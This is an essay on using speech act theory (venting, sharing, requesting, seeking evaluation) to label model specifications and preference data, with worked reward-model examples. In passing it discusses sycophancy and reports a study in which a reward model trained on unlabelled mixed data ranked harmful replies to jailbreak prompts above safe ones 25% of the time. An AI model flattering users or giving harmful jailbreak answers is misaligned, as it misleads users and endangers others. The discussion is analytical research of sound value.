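# Speech act theory as a specification language for assistant behaviour

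## What speech acts are and what they would specify

Speech act theory, a branch of the philosophy of language, classifies utterances by what speakers do in making them, such as requesting, promising, warning or complaining. The same classification might help specify how an AI assistant such as ChatGPT should respond to people. For example, someone could type, "My manager rewrote my whole report again. I spent two weeks on it."

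The writer may be venting, in which case a sentence or two of acknowledgement is probably enough and a list of tips will grate. They may be sharing news, and then a good reply shows interest and perhaps asks what the manager changed. They may be requesting advice, which calls for something usable, such as a way to get the manager's comments at the outline stage. Or they may be asking who was right. An honest reply to that has to withhold judgement, because the assistant has not seen the report and has heard only one side. Sympathy that would be harmless as comfort would here mean taking sides without evidence.

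Task labels, which tag a message by its topic or kind of work, do not separate these cases. Someone using them would file all four under "workplace" or "personal advice", and "personal advice" already presumes one of the four readings. An act label tags what the user is doing with the message: requesting, sharing, venting or seeking evaluation. Whether act labels would better organise the documents and data that shape assistants is an open question, and discussing it first requires some vocabulary.

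### Utterances and acts

An utterance is something a person says or writes on a particular occasion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* defines a speech act as a type of act that a person can perform by openly meaning that they are doing so. Promising, asserting, asking and resigning are speech acts, but convincing is not, since nobody can convince a listener just by meaning to.

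The idea owes most to the Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin, whose *How To Do Things with Words* (1962) distinguishes three things that happen in a single utterance. The first is the act of saying words with a certain sense and reference. The second is the illocutionary act, which is what the speaker does in saying them, such as asking, warning or promising. The third is the perlocutionary effect, which is what the speaker brings about by saying them. In one of Austin's examples, a man says "You can't do that". His illocutionary act is a protest, and the perlocutionary effect may be that the other person stops, or merely gets annoyed. Austin also offered a rough test for telling illocutionary acts from perlocutionary effects. A speaker can warn someone by saying "I warn you that", but "I alarm you that" has no corresponding use.

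Knowing what the words mean does not settle which act the speaker performed. In Austin's example, a hearer can fully understand "It is going to charge" without knowing whether it is a warning or just a remark. Similarly, a reader can understand every word of the message about the report without knowing which act its sender performed.

Acts can also go wrong, and philosophers call the requirements for performing an act properly its felicity conditions. A passer-by who announces a name for a ship has not named it, because they lack the authority. A person who promises to come to lunch with no intention of coming has still promised, though insincerely. These conditions apply to replies as well as messages. Austin described verdicts as findings based on evidence or reasons, and an assistant that rules on the quarrel over the report has very little of either.

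People often perform one act by way of another. The linguist Nicolas Ruytenbeek, in *Indirect Speech Acts*, uses the sentence "Can you open the window?", which is a question about the hearer's ability and, in a stuffy room, also a request to open the window. The request is an indirect speech act because the speaker performs it in addition to the direct act of asking. A speaker can also make a request by making a statement, as in "I want you to do it", an example from the philosopher John Searle's *Indirect speech acts* (1979). If the message about the report is a request for advice at all, it is a request of this kind.

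A speaker can reveal a wish without making an indirect request. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an utterance is an indirect request only if the speaker intends the hearer to take it as a request and the hearer has a feasible way of discerning that intention. Someone who asks a smoker whether he intends to quit may be showing a hope that he will, without suggesting that he do it. Similarly, a user may hope for advice about the manager without asking for it. A label such as "seeking advice" can cover both hoping for advice and asking for it, so whoever defines the label has to decide whether it should.

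The best-known classification of these acts comes from Searle, in *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts*, which sorts them mainly by their point. There are five classes:

- Assertives, which Searle at first called representatives, commit the speaker to something's being the case, as when an employee states that the report is finished.
- Directives are attempts to get the hearer to do something, and they include questions as well as orders and requests, because a question is an attempt to get an answer.
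- Commissives, such as promises, commit the speaker to a future course of action.
- Expressives, such as thanks and apologies, express the speaker's attitude to something whose truth the speaker takes for granted.
- Declarations bring about the state of affairs that they describe, as "You're fired" does when it comes from someone with the authority to say it.

These classes are too coarse to serve as an assistant's labels. A request for advice and a bid for a verdict are both directives, but they call for quite different replies. Searle counts complaining as an assertive with the added feature that it concerns the speaker's interests, so venting and sharing news could also fall into one class. Austin doubted that showing emotion, as when people swear to relieve their feelings, fits neatly into any of his kinds of act. The proposal's act labels are therefore finer than Searle's classes, and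 looser, since some of them name things that a strict theorist might not call speech acts. A message may also need more than one label because, as Searle remarks, people often do several of these things in the same utterance, as when an employee complains and asks for help at once.

### Specifications, preference data and reward models

Developers shape an assistant's behaviour partly through documents and partly through records of people's choices between replies.

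A model specification is a developer's written account of how its model should behave. OpenAI released the first draft of its own in May 2024 (*Introducing the Model Spec*), drawing partly on documentation its staff already used. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the document as a target that OpenAI trains its models toward and evaluates them against. The spec contains hard rules, which neither users nor developers building on the model can override, and a larger number of defaults, which are the assistant's best guess at what to do when nobody has stated a preference. It also includes short example prompts, usually with one reply that complies and one that does not, to show how a principle applies in borderline cases.

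The text affects a model only after staff turn it into training material and tests, and OpenAI acknowledges that training can lag behind the text or accidentally teach behaviour that conflicts with it. The company writes the document mainly for human readers, so that employees and outsiders can argue over what the model ought to do. An index by act label would therefore have to help those readers find the rule for a given case, as well as help with training.

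The message about the report falls under the defaults, since the user has stated no preference. OpenAI gives this kind of missing information as one reason for having explicit policies, since an assistant "rarely knows the user's full situation, intent, downstream use" or what safeguards exist elsewhere. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) began with definitions, then ranked whose instructions prevail, then set out particular principles. In October 2026, with *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI reorganised the guidance around five values, including faithfulness to human intent, and wrote that models need to understand people's intentions and values as well as their specific instructions. OpenAI therefore recognises the difficulty that act labels address, though it organises its rules differently.

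Preference data are records of which of two or more responses a rater preferred. In the simplest case, a model writes two replies to the same message and a rater, either a person or another model, picks the better one. The developer can then use many such choices to train a reward model, a separate model that gives a numerical score to a reply to a given message. Training pushes the preferred reply's score above the rejected one's, and a wider gap means a more confident prediction that raters would choose the higher-scoring reply. The developer then trains the assistant to write replies that score well. Some methods skip the reward model and train the assistant directly on the comparisons, but in both cases the assistant picks up the raters' habits.

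Suppose one reply to the message about the report offers two sentences of sympathy and the other sets out a plan for talking to the manager. A rater who thinks the writer is venting will pick the sympathy, and one who thinks the writer is asking for help will pick the plan. A record of only the message, the replies and the choice doesn't show what the rater thought the writer was doing.

Specifications can influence these choices too, because a developer can give raters written guidance on what counts as a good reply. How far OpenAI has done so is less certain. *OpenAI's Model (behavior) Spec, RLHF transparency, personalization questions*, a commentary on the first draft in the newsletter Interconnects, contains an outsider's plausible guess that the training team already had a similar document and likely used it in collecting data for RLHF. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback,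 is the usual name for collecting choices, fitting a reward model and training the assistant on its scores.

### The proposal and the claims inside it

The proposal is to index the rules in a model specification and the comparisons in preference data by speech act, instead of, or in addition to, task.

In a specification, an entry for venting might require the assistant to acknowledge what happened and hold back advice until the user asks for it. An entry for seeking evaluation might require it to give a frank assessment and name what it cannot know from one side of a story. In preference data, each comparison would be tagged with a speech act, the rater would judge which reply is better for a person performing that act, and the reward model would receive the tag along with the message. The tag could come from the user, an annotator reading the message later, or an automatic classifier, and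 these sources will not always agree.

Replacing task labels with act labels looks hard to defend. Asking for help with a wedding toast and asking for help making a bomb are both requests, but OpenAI uses the bomb as its example of a case for its hard safety boundaries, and the difference is the subject matter. Standards for good code also differ from standards for good health information, whichever speech act the user performs. Adding act labels to task labels is more plausible, but ten task labels and four act labels give forty combinations, and each needs its own rule or a default to inherit, plus enough comparisons to learn from. This takes less work if rules for an act hold across tasks. A programmer who writes "Finally got the parser working!" and a home baker who describes a first successful loaf may both be sharing, and one rule about sharing might serve for both. But programmers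 who share code might usually want someone to check it, in which case sharing code would need its own rule.

The case for act labels depends on three claims, each of which needs its own evidence: that acts can be identified, that they predict which response the user wants, and that they predict it better than task labels do.

Identification requires that annotators, or a model, can tell from the available text which act a user is performing. Agreement between annotators is the usual measure, but two annotators may make the same wrong guess about a stranger's purpose. Typed messages also lack the tone of voice and shared history that help a colleague recognise a complaint. If the message about the report arrives with nothing before it, the text may not contain enough information to determine which act the user is performing.

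Even a correct act label might not help much in predicting what reply the user would like. Searle points out that many illocutionary acts, including statements, are not defined by an intended effect on the hearer. Directives are, so a request for advice is by definition an attempt to get advice, while a statement about a ruined fortnight is not by definition an attempt to get anything. This gives some reason to expect act labels to be most informative when the user is asking for something and least informative when the user is only telling the assistant something, which is also when an assistant most needs help. Labels such as "venting" include a guess about the response the user wants. We can find out whether people who vent do want acknowledgement more than advice by asking them or by trying both.

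If knowing a user's purpose improves the assistant's replies, but nobody can infer that purpose from the message, the sensible remedy is to let users state it or have the assistant ask, because a classifier would only add confident mistakes.

The comparison with task labels is the hardest claim to support and the one a specification writer needs most. Showing that preferences vary with the act is not enough, because they surely vary with the task as well. A fair test would sort the same messages once by act and once by task, then compare how well each sorting, and the two combined, predict the preferred reply. It would also need to include a capable model that reads the whole message without labels, since such a model may already respond to the difference between venting and asking for a verdict. If it does, act labels could still help people write the rules and check whether the model follows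 them, while adding little to what the model does.

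## How philosophers classify speech acts, and where the classifications break down

Austin closed his lectures with a tentative list of five kinds of illocutionary act. Verdictives deliver a finding, as when a jury acquits. Speakers use exercitives, such as ordering, advising and appointing, to decide on or advocate a course of action, and commissives to commit themselves to one. They use expositives, such as affirming and conceding, to expound views and conduct arguments. With behabitives, a class Austin called "a shocker", they react to other people's behaviour and fortunes, as in apologising or cursing.

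Searle complained that Austin had classified English verbs rather than acts. People can announce an order, a promise or a report, so announcing is a way of performing an act, not a separate kind of act. He also found no consistent principle behind the classes. Austin lists "describe" as both a verdictive and an expositive, and Searle thought very many verbs would fit two classes equally well. Two readers using an index of rules with that fault would look up the same case under different rules.

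### Force and content

Searle separates the content of an utterance from its force, which is what the speaker does with that content, and writes the two together as F(p), where F is the force and p the content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with "The door is shut", "Is the door shut?" and "Shut the door!" All three have the same content, that the door is shut, but the speaker asserts it in the first, asks about it in the second and orders the hearer to make it true in the third. The words do not always settle the force, and we can know that someone made a promise without knowing what they promised.

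Act labels describe an utterance's force (F), and task labels mostly describe its content (p). The match is rough because a label such as "summarising" names something the user wants done and so already implies a request. But if force and content vary independently, neither kind of label can replace the other, which is a theoretical reason to use both.

Searle lists twelve ways speech acts can differ and builds his classes mainly on three of them. The most important is the illocutionary point, the purpose of each kind of act.

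Another is direction of fit, which he explains with an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. A man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he takes. Suppose both lists say "bacon" but the man has actually bought pork chops. The detective can correct his list by changing the word, but the shopper can't correct his mistake that way. An assertion is like the detective's list, since the words have to match the world. With a request or a promise, as with the shopper's list, the world has to come to match the words.

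The remaining criterion is the psychological state the speaker expresses. Speakers express a belief when they state something and a desire when they request something, even if they are insincere.

In *Linguistic Communication and Speech Acts* (1979), Bach and Harnish classify communicative acts by the attitudes speakers express. On their account, a speaker expresses an attitude by intending the hearer to take the utterance as a reason to believe that the speaker has the attitude, and to recognise that intention. Their definitions usually pair an attitude towards the content with an intention about the hearer. A speaker who requests something expresses a desire that the hearer do it, and an intention that the hearer do it at least partly because of that desire. A speaker who gives advice expresses a belief that the hearer has reason to do something, and an intention that the hearer treat this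 belief as a reason to do it.

| Searle's class | Direction of fit | State expressed | Nearest class in Bach and Harnish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assertives | Words to world | Belief | Constatives |
| Directives | World to words | Desire | Directives |
| Commissives | World to words | Intention | Commissives |
| Expressives | None, because the speaker takes the content for granted | Varies: gratitude, regret and so on | Acknowledgments |
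| Declarations | Both at once | None | Effectives and verdictives, which depend on convention |

The two schemes are broadly similar, but Bach and Harnish's definitions are more useful to someone writing rules for replies because they often state what the speaker intends the hearer to think or do.

### From felicity conditions to clauses

Searle's book *Speech Acts* (1969) sorts the felicity conditions for particular acts into four kinds, which the linguist Jerrold Sadock sets out in a handbook chapter. Propositional content conditions restrict what the act can be about. Preparatory conditions concern the circumstances, and the sincerity condition concerns the speaker's state of mind. The essential condition states what the utterance counts as.

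The table below gives Searle's conditions for requesting, a matching set for seeking evaluation, and a clause a developer could draw from each. Seeking evaluation is a special case of requesting in which the speaker wants a judgement. Suppose the user from the earlier example pastes in the report and asks, "Is this any good?"

| Condition | Requesting | Seeking evaluation | Clause for the assistant |
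|---|---|---|---|
| Propositional content | A future act by the hearer | A future judgement by the hearer on a particular thing | Give a judgement, and give it on what the user asked about |
| Preparatory (ability) | The hearer is able to do it, and the speaker believes this | The hearer has seen the thing and is competent to judge it | State what the assistant has not seen or cannot judge |
| Preparatory (need) | It is not obvious to both that the hearer would do it anyway | The speaker does not already have the hearer's judgement | Do not hand the user's own opinion back as an independent one |
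| Sincerity | The speaker wants the hearer to do it | The speaker wants a sincere judgement | Do not offer praise that the assistant does not hold |
| Essential | Counts as an attempt to get the hearer to do it | Counts as an attempt to get the judgement | Do not substitute comfort, or a rewritten report, for the verdict |

The clause on praise is difficult because nobody is sure whether an assistant holds judgements at all. A developer can still test something close to it by checking that the assistant's verdict on the report stays the same when the user says that a stranger wrote it.

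Felicity conditions govern the request and the clauses govern the reply, so translating one into the other needs a justification. For directives, direction of fit provides most of that justification. A request is fulfilled only when the hearer does what the speaker asked, so a full description of the request also describes the reply that would fulfil it. That description doesn't settle whether the hearer ought to comply, since a request for help making a bomb can also meet all of Searle's conditions.

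The conditions also don't settle how an assistant should respond to users who ask for honesty but hope for praise. Bach and Harnish argue that a speaker can express an attitude that both parties know the speaker doesn't have. If a man with alcohol on his breath and an empty bottle at his feet tells you he has not been drinking, he has still stated that he hasn't. By the same reasoning, a user who hopes for praise has still asked for a judgement. Giving an honest judgement seems the better default, since an assistant that gives users the praise they hope for will drift into sycophancy, meaning flattery or agreement at the expense of accuracy. But this is a policy decision that the developer has to make.

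### Where venting and sharing belong

Venting and sharing are harder to classify. "My manager rewrote my whole report again" passes Searle's simplest test for an assertive because it is true or false. But one of his preparatory conditions for asserting is that it not be obvious to both speaker and hearer that the hearer already knows. An employee who says this to a colleague who watched it happen has therefore made a defective assertion, even though there is nothing wrong with it as venting.

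Expressives are the natural alternative, since venting conveys a feeling. But Searle's expressives ascribe a property to the speaker or the hearer, and the manager is neither. "I spent two weeks on it" fits better because it is about the speaker, so the message belongs partly to each of two classes. Bach and Harnish's acknowledgments fit even less well, because they express feelings towards the hearer, and the writer isn't irritated with the assistant.

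Sharing is closer to an assertive. Bach and Harnish's constatives include a subclass called informatives, such as telling and disclosing, in which the speaker presumes that the hearer does not yet believe the news. "Finally got the parser working!" seems to belong there. If the assistant replied "Noted", it would register the information, which is all an informative requires, but the programmer would reasonably feel snubbed. The message also expresses pleasure at the programmer's own success, but that does not make it an acknowledgment either.

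Both taxonomies do cover the replies. Bach and Harnish define condoling as expressing sympathy for the hearer's misfortune, and congratulating as expressing gladness at the hearer's good fortune. Venting typically invites something like condolence, while sharing typically invites something like congratulation. These invited replies distinguish venting and sharing from each other and from plain reporting.

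Conversation analysts, who study recordings of ordinary talk, have long treated turns in this way. They call two turns that belong together, such as a question and an answer or two greetings, an adjacency pair. After the first turn, people expect a certain kind of second turn and notice if it is missing. In *The rejection of advice* (1981), Gail Jefferson and John Lee examined conversations in which one person told another about a trouble, and found that the tellers often resisted advice. They contrasted these conversations with service encounters, where attention is on the problem rather than on the person who has it. A message to an assistant could plausibly belong to either kind of conversation.

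Searle doubted that pairing speech acts, such as a question with an answer, would explain much of conversation. In *Conversation* (1992) he accepted that questions, offers and greetings constrain what comes next, but he thought assertions hardly constrain it. If he is right, the rules for assertion cannot determine how an assistant should reply when a user vents.

A rule about a speech act can also be circular. If "venting" means "telling a trouble in a way that invites acknowledgement", then the rule that assistants should acknowledge venting is true by definition, and the difficulty moves to deciding which messages are venting. A definition that mentions only the message, such as "reports a trouble and asks for nothing", avoids this, so the rule can be tested.

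### From the literal act to the indirect one

Since people often perform one act by way of another, an act label may have to record something that the words do not express. Searle's account of how hearers work this out is in *Indirect speech acts*. A student suggests going to the movies, and a friend answers, "I have to study for an exam." Searle reconstructs the student's reasoning in ten steps, which condense to six:

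1. The friend has answered a proposal with a statement about an exam.
2. The friend is presumably cooperating, so the answer should be relevant to the proposal.
3. A relevant answer would accept the proposal, reject it, counter it or discuss it, and the literal statement does none of these.
4. The friend therefore probably means more than the literal statement.
5. Studying takes up much of an evening and so does a film, so the friend probably cannot do both.
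6. Being able to do something is a preparatory condition on agreeing to do it. The friend has given a reason for being unable to agree, and so is probably rejecting the proposal.

Felicity conditions also help a hearer interpret "Can you pass the salt?" The hearer's ability to act is a preparatory condition on requesting, so a diner who asks about an ability that nobody doubts probably wants the salt. Hearers seldom need to reason through each step. Bach and Harnish suggest that precedent shortens the inference for familiar phrasings, though they insist that it remains an inference.

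The message about the report gives a hearer much less evidence of a request. The writer mentions nothing that the assistant could do or that they want it to do, so none of the conditions on requesting come up. The message also isn't a reply to an earlier turn, so there is no mismatch like the one that alerts the student in Searle's example. A hearer can still wonder why anyone would tell an assistant this, and conclude that the writer wants help. But that depends on an assumption about what assistants are for, which someone who uses one as a confidant would not share. "I wish I knew how to handle her" would be a much safer basis for giving advice.

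### Whether an utterance has one force

Critics from linguistics and conversation analysis doubt that an utterance has a single, identifiable force. Stephen Levinson, in *Pragmatics* (1983), argued that speakers often perform several acts with one utterance and that no general procedure can identify the right act from words and context. He also pointed out that replies may address what a speaker is leading up to rather than what the speaker has just done.

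Bach and Harnish borrow an example from the linguist Ann Weiser that shows how awkward it can be to classify an utterance. A boy asks a girl, "Are you doing anything tonight?" If she says no, he will treat his question as an invitation, and if she says yes, he can pretend that it was only a question. She may also reply that she is busy but free tomorrow, which answers an invitation he has not openly made. Anyone who had to label his question before hearing her reply would have to decide whether it was an invitation, which he had deliberately left open.

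Emanuel Schegloff's *Presequences and indirection* (1988) discusses a mother who asks her son whether he knows who is going to a meeting. The son says "Who?" because he thinks she is about to tell him. She answers that she doesn't know, and he then tells her whom he expects to be there. He first took her question as the prelude to an announcement, then as a request for information. Schegloff argues that the participants relied on a turn's position in the sequence, which an analysis of isolated sentences leaves out.

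Speech act theorists can account for some of this. Searle counts a protest as both an expression of disapproval and a petition for change, which describes some complaints to assistants fairly well. Bach and Harnish hold that an utterance can belong to more than one type even when the types are clearly defined. Marcin Lewiński, in *Illocutionary pluralism* (2021), goes further and rejects the assumption that each utterance has just one primary force.

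It is therefore reasonable to allow several labels for a message, as some annotation schemes do, but this creates a problem for a specification. If a message is both venting and a request for advice, one rule requires the assistant to hold advice back and the other requires it to give some. The writer then needs a rule of precedence, perhaps that the assistant should answer an explicit request and keep the acknowledgement to a sentence. Schegloff's example is more troublesome because it suggests that the first message's label may need changing after the second message.

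### Who or what settles the force

Philosophers also disagree about what makes an utterance one act rather than another. Austin held that illocutionary acts depend on convention, as naming a ship does. P. F. Strawson replied that such ceremonies are not typical, and that in ordinary talk an act succeeds when the hearer recognises what the speaker intends. Searle defended a role for convention by arguing that speakers follow rules for each kind of act. Sadock gives an example that supports Strawson. A host can thank a guest by saying "Oh, I love chocolates", even though no convention of English makes that sentence an act of thanking.

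If convention settled an utterance's force, annotators could in principle determine its act label from the words and the setting, but if the speaker's intention settles it, the label is a guess about what the user intended.

In *Reimagining Illocutionary Force*, McDonald (2021) argues instead that speaker and hearer determine an utterance's force together. On her theory, an utterance is an order if the hearer shows that they took it as an order and the speaker then shows that they accept that reading. She discusses a case from the philosopher Quill Kukla, in which a factory manager named Celia gives orders that her male workers treat as requests. McDonald thinks the workers shouldn't decide alone what Celia did, because speakers should have more say over their own words than hearers do. Celia can correct the workers or let their reading stand, and McDonald thinks this choice affects which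 act Celia performed.

This suits an assistant in one respect, because its reply shows how it has interpreted the message and the user can object with something like "I wasn't asking for tips." A specification could require the assistant to make its interpretation clear and to change course without fuss when the user objects.

The theory is riskier as a way of labelling stored conversations. Users who receive unwanted advice may skim it and carry on, or thank the assistant out of habit. If carrying on counts as acceptance, their messages will be labelled as requests for advice, and training on those labels would reinforce the assistant's mistakes. Labelling messages by what users intended is safer, even though intention is harder to observe.

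### Talking to machines

All these theories describe people talking to people. Gvoždiak (2025), in *Pragmatics beyond humans*, argues that the dominant approach, which descends from Paul Grice's work on speakers' intentions, relies on assumptions about humans that suit language models badly. Gvoždiak considers probabilistic models of communication more compatible with such systems. In a simple model of this type, a listener weighs how likely a person with each purpose would be to write these words, and how common each purpose is:

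P(purpose | message) ∝ P(message | purpose) × P(purpose)

The message about the report would get a probability for each act instead of a single label. An assistant could then consider how bad each mistake would be, and ask for clarification when two readings are almost equally likely but call for very different replies.

Gvoždiak's criticism weakens labels for users' acts less than it weakens theories of what the assistant does in reply, because users are people with purposes even when they are typing to a machine. Bach and Harnish define condoling as expressing sympathy, and it is doubtful that an assistant has any. They also allow for perfunctory acknowledgments, in which the speaker only means to meet a social expectation, and note that people generally accept these as courtesy. "That sounds frustrating" could be acceptable as a courtesy of this kind, provided the assistant does not claim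 to have been through the same thing. But Bach and Harnish also observe that people expect the feeling to be genuine on serious occasions, and a specification has no human model to copy for those.

Sterken and Kirkpatrick, in *Conversational Alignment With Artificial Intelligence in Context* (2025), keep more of the human theory. They argue that participants in a conversation need to be able to recognise attempted speech acts, and that an assistant should meet such human norms. They question whether current language models fully can, partly because fixed prompts are a poor substitute for a context that two parties build up as they talk. An act label has the same weakness if the assistant never revises it.

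People may also talk to machines differently. *Speech acts redux* (Lee, 2020) applied a version of Searle's classes to voice assistants and found that people mostly gave them orders. When told "the sky is gray", Siri did not understand, and Google Assistant found a video of "California Dreamin'", a song with those words in its lyrics. Today's chatbots handle such remarks easily, but people may still treat assistants as a service. If so, a complaint typed to an assistant is more likely to be a request for help than the same complaint made to a friend, and a developer who estimated P(purpose) from human conversation would get it wrong.

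## Why a missing label for the user's purpose distorts preference data

Without a record of the sender's purpose, a reward model has to give a reply the same score whether the sender is venting or wants advice. A score that suits one purpose may be wrong for the other, however many comparisons the developer collects.

### From choices to scores

Most reward models rely on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that can also rate sports teams from their results. Each reply has a score r, and the probability that a rater prefers one reply to another depends only on the difference between their scores. If V is a sympathetic reply and A is a reply with advice, then

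P(V preferred to A) = σ(r_V − r_A), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

The function σ turns any gap into a probability. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives about 73% and a gap of 2 gives about 88%. Training starts from the recorded choices and looks for the scores that make them most probable. With only two replies, if V wins a share p of the comparisons, the fitted gap is ln(p / (1 − p)).

The formula allows for inconsistent choices, but as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out, it assumes that all raters share the same underlying preferences. It therefore treats a rater who picks advice because they want it the same as one who prefers sympathy but clicked carelessly.

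### One message, two purposes

Suppose 1,000 people send the message about the rewritten report, and each chooses between a sympathetic reply (V) and advice (A). In this invented example, 600 are venting and pick sympathy 90% of the time, while 400 want advice and pick sympathy 20% of the time. Sympathy then wins 540 + 80 = 620 of the 1,000 comparisons.

| Comparisons | V's share of wins | Reward gap, r_V − r_A |
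|---|---|---|
| Senders who are venting | 90% | 2.20 |
| Senders who want advice | 20% | −1.39 |
| Everyone together | 62% | 0.49 |

The pooled reward model scores sympathy higher for everyone, so an assistant that maximises that score will always offer sympathy. Of the 400 people who want advice, 320 get the reply they would have rejected. More data would only give a more precise estimate of 0.49. The small gap also makes it look as if people mildly prefer sympathy, when both groups have strong preferences that partly cancel out.

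### Hidden context and the Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call anything that affects a rater's choice but is not an input to the reward model hidden context, such as the sender's purpose or the rater's identity. They proved that a Bradley–Terry reward model with hidden context ranks replies by Borda count, a score from a voting rule that here equals a reply's average probability of beating the other replies. The proof assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a model flexible enough to give each reply any score.

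The Borda count always picks the majority's favourite when there are two replies, but not always when there are three. Suppose the developer adds A2, a weaker version of the advice, and that everyone now chooses consistently. The 600 people venting rank the replies V, A, A2, and the 400 who want advice rank them A, A2, V. Sympathy beats each of the others 60% of the time, so its average is 60%. The better advice beats sympathy only 40% of the time but always beats the weaker advice, so its average is 70%. The reward model now ranks the better advice first, although most senders still prefer sympathy. The purpose the assistant serves therefore depends on which extra replies the developer happened to include. If the developer separated the comparisons by purpose, sympathy would come first for the people venting and advice for those who want it, with or without A2.

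The Borda count can also give too little weight to how much a reply matters to people. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions chatbot whose customers mostly have high incomes and prefer not to read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students. Leaving the grants out spares the majority a small inconvenience and greatly harms the minority, but the learned scores favour leaving them out. Similarly, most people who complain about a manager might like sympathy slightly better, while a few urgently need to know how to contest a dismissal. The researchers also proved that no method can always work out from comparisons alone how replies rank by average benefit.

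The researchers tested the idea on a public dataset in which raters had judged half the comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. They trained one reward model on the whole mixture, without labels showing which criterion applied to each comparison. They gave the models pairs of replies to jailbreak prompts, which are messages written to trick an assistant into a harmful answer. The mixed model scored the harmful reply above the safe one 25% of the time, compared with 4% for a model trained only on the harmlessness data. It was also slightly less accurate at judging helpfulness than a model trained only on the helpfulness data (68% against 73%). This closely resembles a missing act label, since the raters knew the criterion but the training data omitted it.

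Siththaranjan and colleagues also trained models to predict a range of scores for each reply. In one version, the visible text accounted for 89% of the variation in scores in the helpfulness data and 77% in the harmlessness data, but only 53% in the mixture. A developer could use this method to detect that information is missing, but not to identify it.

### How accurate the label has to be

The obvious remedy is to give the reward model an act label along with the message. In *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) write the Bradley–Terry formula so that scores depend on the user's intent. They show that the reward model's total error is at most the error in judging replies when the context is known plus the error in working out the context, with the second error weighted by how much the preferred reply depends on the context.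 A wrong label is therefore harmless when the labelled and actual purposes call for the same reply, but it matters a lot when the label confuses sympathy with advice.

Suppose the label is right 80% of the time for each kind of sender. It marks 560 messages as venting, 480 of them correctly, and sympathy wins 80% of those comparisons. It marks the other 440 as seeking advice, and sympathy wins only 39% of those. The assistant should now send the second group advice instead of sympathy.

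When the labels are 60% accurate, sympathetic replies win 68% of the comparisons labelled venting and 55% of those labelled advice. Sympathy is more likely to win under either label, so the label doesn't affect which type of reply to choose.

The threshold lies where sympathy wins exactly half the comparisons labelled advice. If the accuracy is a, that group contains 600(1 − a) people who are really venting and 400a who really want advice. Someone venting picks sympathy 90% of the time, which is 0.4 above one half. Someone who wants advice picks it 20% of the time, which is 0.3 below. Advice becomes the better reply when

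400a × 0.3 > 600(1 − a) × 0.4,

which simplifies to 120a > 240(1 − a), or a > 2/3.

| Accuracy of the label | V wins when labelled venting | V wins when labelled advice | Senders who get the reply they prefer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No label | 62% | 62% | 62% |
| 60% | 68% | 55% | 62% |
| 80% | 80% | 39% | 72% |
| 100% | 90% | 20% | 86% |

The last column assumes the assistant sends whichever reply wins more often under each label. Even a fairly good label recovers less than half of the possible improvement.

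The two-thirds threshold depends on how many senders are venting. It would fall to 57% if half were venting and rise to 84% if 80% were. So labels have to be most accurate for the rarer purposes. Overall accuracy can also be misleading, since a classifier that marked every message as venting would be right 60% of the time in this example but would be useless. The value of the labels therefore depends heavily on how well annotators agree about each act.

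Inaccurate labels do more harm in a written rule than in a reward model. If a specification required advice whenever the label was "advice", a label with 60% accuracy would give only 57% of senders the reply they prefer, which is worse than having no label. A reward model trained with the same labels would learn to give them less weight. But if careful annotators label the training data and a less accurate classifier labels the live messages, the reward model will give the label too much weight.

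### Evidence from real preference data

Raters often disagree in real preference data, but missing purposes seem to explain only part of the disagreement. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two datasets in which several people judged each pair of replies. Raters diverged on 39% of pairs in one and 24% in the other. In samples of these disputed pairs, about a fifth involved an underspecified task. Differences over length were more common, at 38% and 44% in the two samples. Some of these may also come from purpose, since someone venting may want a shorter reply than someone who wants a plan, but others are surely just taste. Standard reward models favoured one reply about as strongly on the disputed pairs as on pairs where raters agreed.

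Giving raters the missing context helps somewhat. *Contextualized Evaluations* (Malaviya, Chang and colleagues, 2024) added follow-up questions and answers to 1,881 underspecified queries, covering things like the user's expertise, intent and preferred format. With this context, agreement rose by 8 to 11 percentage points among AI judges. Among human judges, who rated a smaller sample, it rose by 3 to 5 points, and those increases were not statistically significant. The context also reversed some results. AI judges comparing the same replies preferred Gemini 1.5 Flash's to GPT-4o's by 53% to 39% without context, but GPT-4o's by 54% to 46% with it. Human judges narrowly preferred Gemini's in both conditions. Intent was only one part of the context, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of an act label.

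Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) proved in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that anonymous either/or choices are not enough to distinguish lasting disagreement from random inconsistency, or from forced picks by raters with no preference. In the example, sympathy would also win 62% of the time if 24% of senders always chose it and the other 76% tossed a coin.

Their remedy is to let raters abstain, which shows how many have no preference, and to ask some raters the same question twice. In the example, two randomly chosen senders would disagree about 47% of the time, while one sender asked twice would give different answers only 24% of the time. A gap like that indicates lasting differences between people, but it doesn't show whether the differences concern purpose or taste. A developer who wants to know should also ask raters what they thought the sender was doing.

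### Choosing a reply, and when to ask

An assistant that is unsure of the user's purpose should choose the reply with the highest expected value, meaning its value for each possible act weighted by how likely that act is. It should ask only if the expected gain from the answer exceeds the cost of asking. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, write the gain from a question q as

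gain(q) = Σ P(answer) × (value of the best reply given that answer) − (value of the best reply now).

Suppose a reply scores one point if the sender prefers it and zero otherwise. Without a label, sympathy scores 0.62 on average and advice 0.38. If the assistant asks and gets a truthful answer, the average rises to 0.86, a gain of 0.24. With the label that is 80% accurate, asking gains 0.22 when the label is "advice" but only 0.09 when it is "venting". If the inconvenience of being asked is equivalent to losing 0.1 points, the assistant should ask when the label is "advice" and offer sympathy without asking when it is "venting".

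The best reply can differ from the one that fits the most likely speech act. If the right reply mattered three times as much to people who want advice as to people who are venting, advice would be worth 1.02 points and sympathy 0.78, even though 60% of senders are venting.

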